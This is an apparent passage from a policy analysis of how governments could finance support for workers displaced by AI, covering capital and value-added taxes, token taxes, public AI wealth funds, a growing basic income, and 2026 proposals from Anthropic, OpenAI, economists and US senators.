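Displacement moves income from wages to more lightly taxed capital. Suppose a government takes 30% of labour income and 15% of capital income. It collects 24% of output when labour receives 60% of income, and about 22% when labour's share falls to 45%, as in the extreme scenario.

The economy is also a third larger, so revenue still rises by about a fifth. That covers only about two fifths of the cost of restoring cognitive workers' income. The rest could come from raising the tax on capital income from 15% to about 24%, if investment didn't fall, or from a value-added tax (VAT) of about 15% on spending equal to a third of output.

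Capital taxes raise money where income is growing, without taxing displaced workers. But they discourage investment, and in Korinek and Suh's model more capital keeps wages up. Companies can also move profits abroad, and a large tax increase announced during the transition would give them a strong reason to do so.

A value-added tax (VAT) applies to consumption, regardless of where the income came from. It also covers what foreign AI companies sell to domestic customers. The United States is the only OECD country without one, as Anthropic notes, so it would have to build the whole system. Australia began collecting its version in July 2000, about a year after passing it. The main objection is that a VAT raises prices for people who spend everything they have, including the unemployed. Cutting taxes on wages can offset this, but not for people without wages. Introducing a VAT during mass layoffs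 would also reduce spending when demand was already weak. Both problems are smaller if the tax starts at a low rate while most people have jobs.

Governments could also tax AI. Lee Lockwood and Anton Korinek, whose proposals Anthropic summarises, suggest taxing tokens, the units of text that AI systems process, while people do most of the economy's consuming. If AI systems became large consumers of resources, a tax on computing power might work better, although it would distort investment. Developers could reduce what they owe under a fixed charge per token by making each token cover more text, since they decide how their systems split text.

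### Public ownership of AI capital

A public fund could buy shares in AI companies and their suppliers and pay dividends to all citizens, so that everyone would receive some of the gains if income moved from workers to shareholders. The dividends would rise automatically with profits. Alaska has done something similar with its oil money since 1982.

A fund's return depends heavily on when it buys shares. Suppose a share costs $100 before investors expect AI to do nearly all work and $400 afterwards. A fund that buys early gets four times as many shares for its money as one that buys late. The late buyer gets an ordinary return, because the price already includes the expected profits.

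Buying early is also risky. If AI shares crash, the public loses money just when a recession is putting people out of work. Competition could pass most of the gains to customers, leaving little for shareholders. A government that owns a large part of an AI company may also hesitate to regulate it. A broad fund limits these risks but gains less if AI profits soar. Countries without large AI companies have a stronger reason to buy, since foreign owners would otherwise take much of the income from automation.

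Individual accounts are a variant. US law already gives children born between 2025 and 2028 an account with $1,000 in it. At a 7% return, that grows to about $3,400 in 18 years but only $1,225 in three. Anthropic wants to extend the accounts to young workers and people in exposed occupations, but concedes that the accounts can't make up for job losses that come soon.

### A small basic income that can grow

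A basic income is a regular payment to everybody, whether or not they work. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs suggest starting with a small one and raising it as the value of labour falls. Paying every US adult $100 a month would cost about 1% of GDP. The payments would make little difference to most households, but they would create a list of recipients and a working system for paying them, so in a crisis Congress would only have to change the amount.

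The increase could also be automatic. Suppose the law added half of any fall in labour's share of income below 60%. At today's output, the payment would be about $200 a month if the labour share fell as in the substantial scenario and $740 if it fell as in the extreme one. Nobody would have to show why they were out of work, and graduates would be covered. But the payment would respond late, because the labour share is a slow indicator that statisticians often revise.

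The objection is that universal payments give each person too little to replace a lost salary. At $740 a month, a programmer who had lost a $90,000 salary would get back about a tenth of it, and neighbours who still had jobs would receive the same amount. Unemployment insurance does more for each displaced worker at much lower cost, at least until benefits run out. Some people would also work less. In a US trial that paid 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years, recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. That reduction would matter while employers still needed workers, but much less if machines could do the work.

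### What companies, economists and Congress have proposed

AI's economic effects were barely on the federal agenda before 2026, according to Brookings. Anthropic's June 2026 framework is the most detailed plan from an AI company.

At about 5% unemployment, Anthropic proposes capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants and tax credits for firms that move workers into new roles. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits, pay people who have used them up or never found a first job, and support rules that slow displacement equally at all firms. When unemployment exceeds historical peaks, it would let benefits converge on a common floor and consider new taxes, a basic income and public funds that own AI investments, though it isn't ready to recommend particular policies for that stage.

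The unemployment levels need more detail before they could work as triggers. Anthropic doesn't specify how long unemployment must stay at a level, or which peak counts. The extreme scenario's 11.9% is above every annual average since the Second World War but below the 14.8% of April 2020. The order of the policies is a more serious weakness, because new taxes and a basic income take years to set up but are in the last tier. Anthropic does say that governments should design later responses in advance. It puts the capital accounts first because they need time to grow, and the same reasoning applies to a tax system.

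OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund, a tax system that relies less on wages, and temporary benefits that start and stop automatically when indicators cross preset levels.

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and researchers, including 15 Nobel laureates, signed the statement "We Must Act Now". It contains no specific legislation, according to Human Resources Director's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* (2026). Korinek, who helped organise it, argued that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". In November, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth also argued, in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), that uncertainty about the pace is no excuse for inaction. It emphasised policies that can help workers now.

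Wyden and three other Senate Democrats introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on 23 October 2026. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that the bill would set federal minimum standards for benefits, cover more kinds of workers and allow up to 52 weeks of payments when unemployment reaches 8.5%. The wider coverage would help in any scenario, including the substantial one, in which unemployment never reaches 8.5%. Wyden had already proposed full federal funding of extended benefits and better triggers for them in the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025).

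*Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a companion bill that would put an excise tax on data centres. Senator Mark Kelly wants to tax the profits of large technology companies to pay for benefits and training. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) also describes a plan by Representative Greg Casar for a token tax that rises with unemployment. This tax would bring in more money as need grew, but it would also rise in an ordinary recession.

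None of these bills is likely to pass soon. Congress had about three weeks of business left in early December (National Law Review, *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026*, 2026), and unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January. Wyden will then chair the Senate Finance Committee (KLCC, *Sen. Ron Wyden on Nvidia and Epstein*, 2026), so he can reintroduce his bills. Democrats will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate and at least 259 seats in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), which is not enough to override a presidential veto.

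### Waiting until after a threshold

Workers can win concessions partly because employers need them. A strike at an insurer is costly if nobody else can handle the claims. Once AI can do every task, the insurer could replace the strikers with machines, and governments would have less reason to heed workers because they would depend less on taxing wages. Measures that owners of capital would resist may therefore be easier to pass before then. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* says that strong social insurance and low unemployment help workers leave bad jobs, which gives them some leverage now.

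This argument has limits. People could still vote, and Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in a November 2026 NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. A much richer economy could also afford more generous transfers. Waiting is most harmful for measures that become more expensive or whose opponents become stronger.

| Measure | Where it helps | If adopted after the all-tasks threshold |
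|---|---|---|
| Modern benefit and payment systems | Every path | Still useful, but people wait months for money |
| Longer unemployment benefits with a trigger | Every path, including ordinary recessions | Less suitable, because few people have jobs to return to |
| Trigger by occupation | Uneven displacement, gradual or sudden | Little use once machines can do every job |
| Value-added tax at a low rate | Every path | Keeps most of its value |
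| Much higher taxes on capital | Mainly a sudden transition | Harder to pass and to collect |
| Public stake in AI companies | Pays most in a sudden transition | Loses much of its value, because shares cost more |
| Small basic income that can grow | Mainly a sudden transition | Still possible, but recipients have less leverage |

Unemployment is the wrong trigger for a public stake because AI could reach the threshold for a sudden transition while unemployment is still low. Korinek lists earlier signs of approaching AGI, including research breakthroughs, new products, use across the economy, and movements in financial markets. Share prices and interest rates reflect expectations about the future, but a bubble would also move them.

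In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away a rising share of any profits above a set fraction of world output. Profits are a relatively clear trigger because they are hard to mistake for something else. The promise costs a company almost nothing while such profits look unlikely, so it is much easier to obtain early. It would still need a court or government able to enforce it against a company that had become extraordinarily rich.
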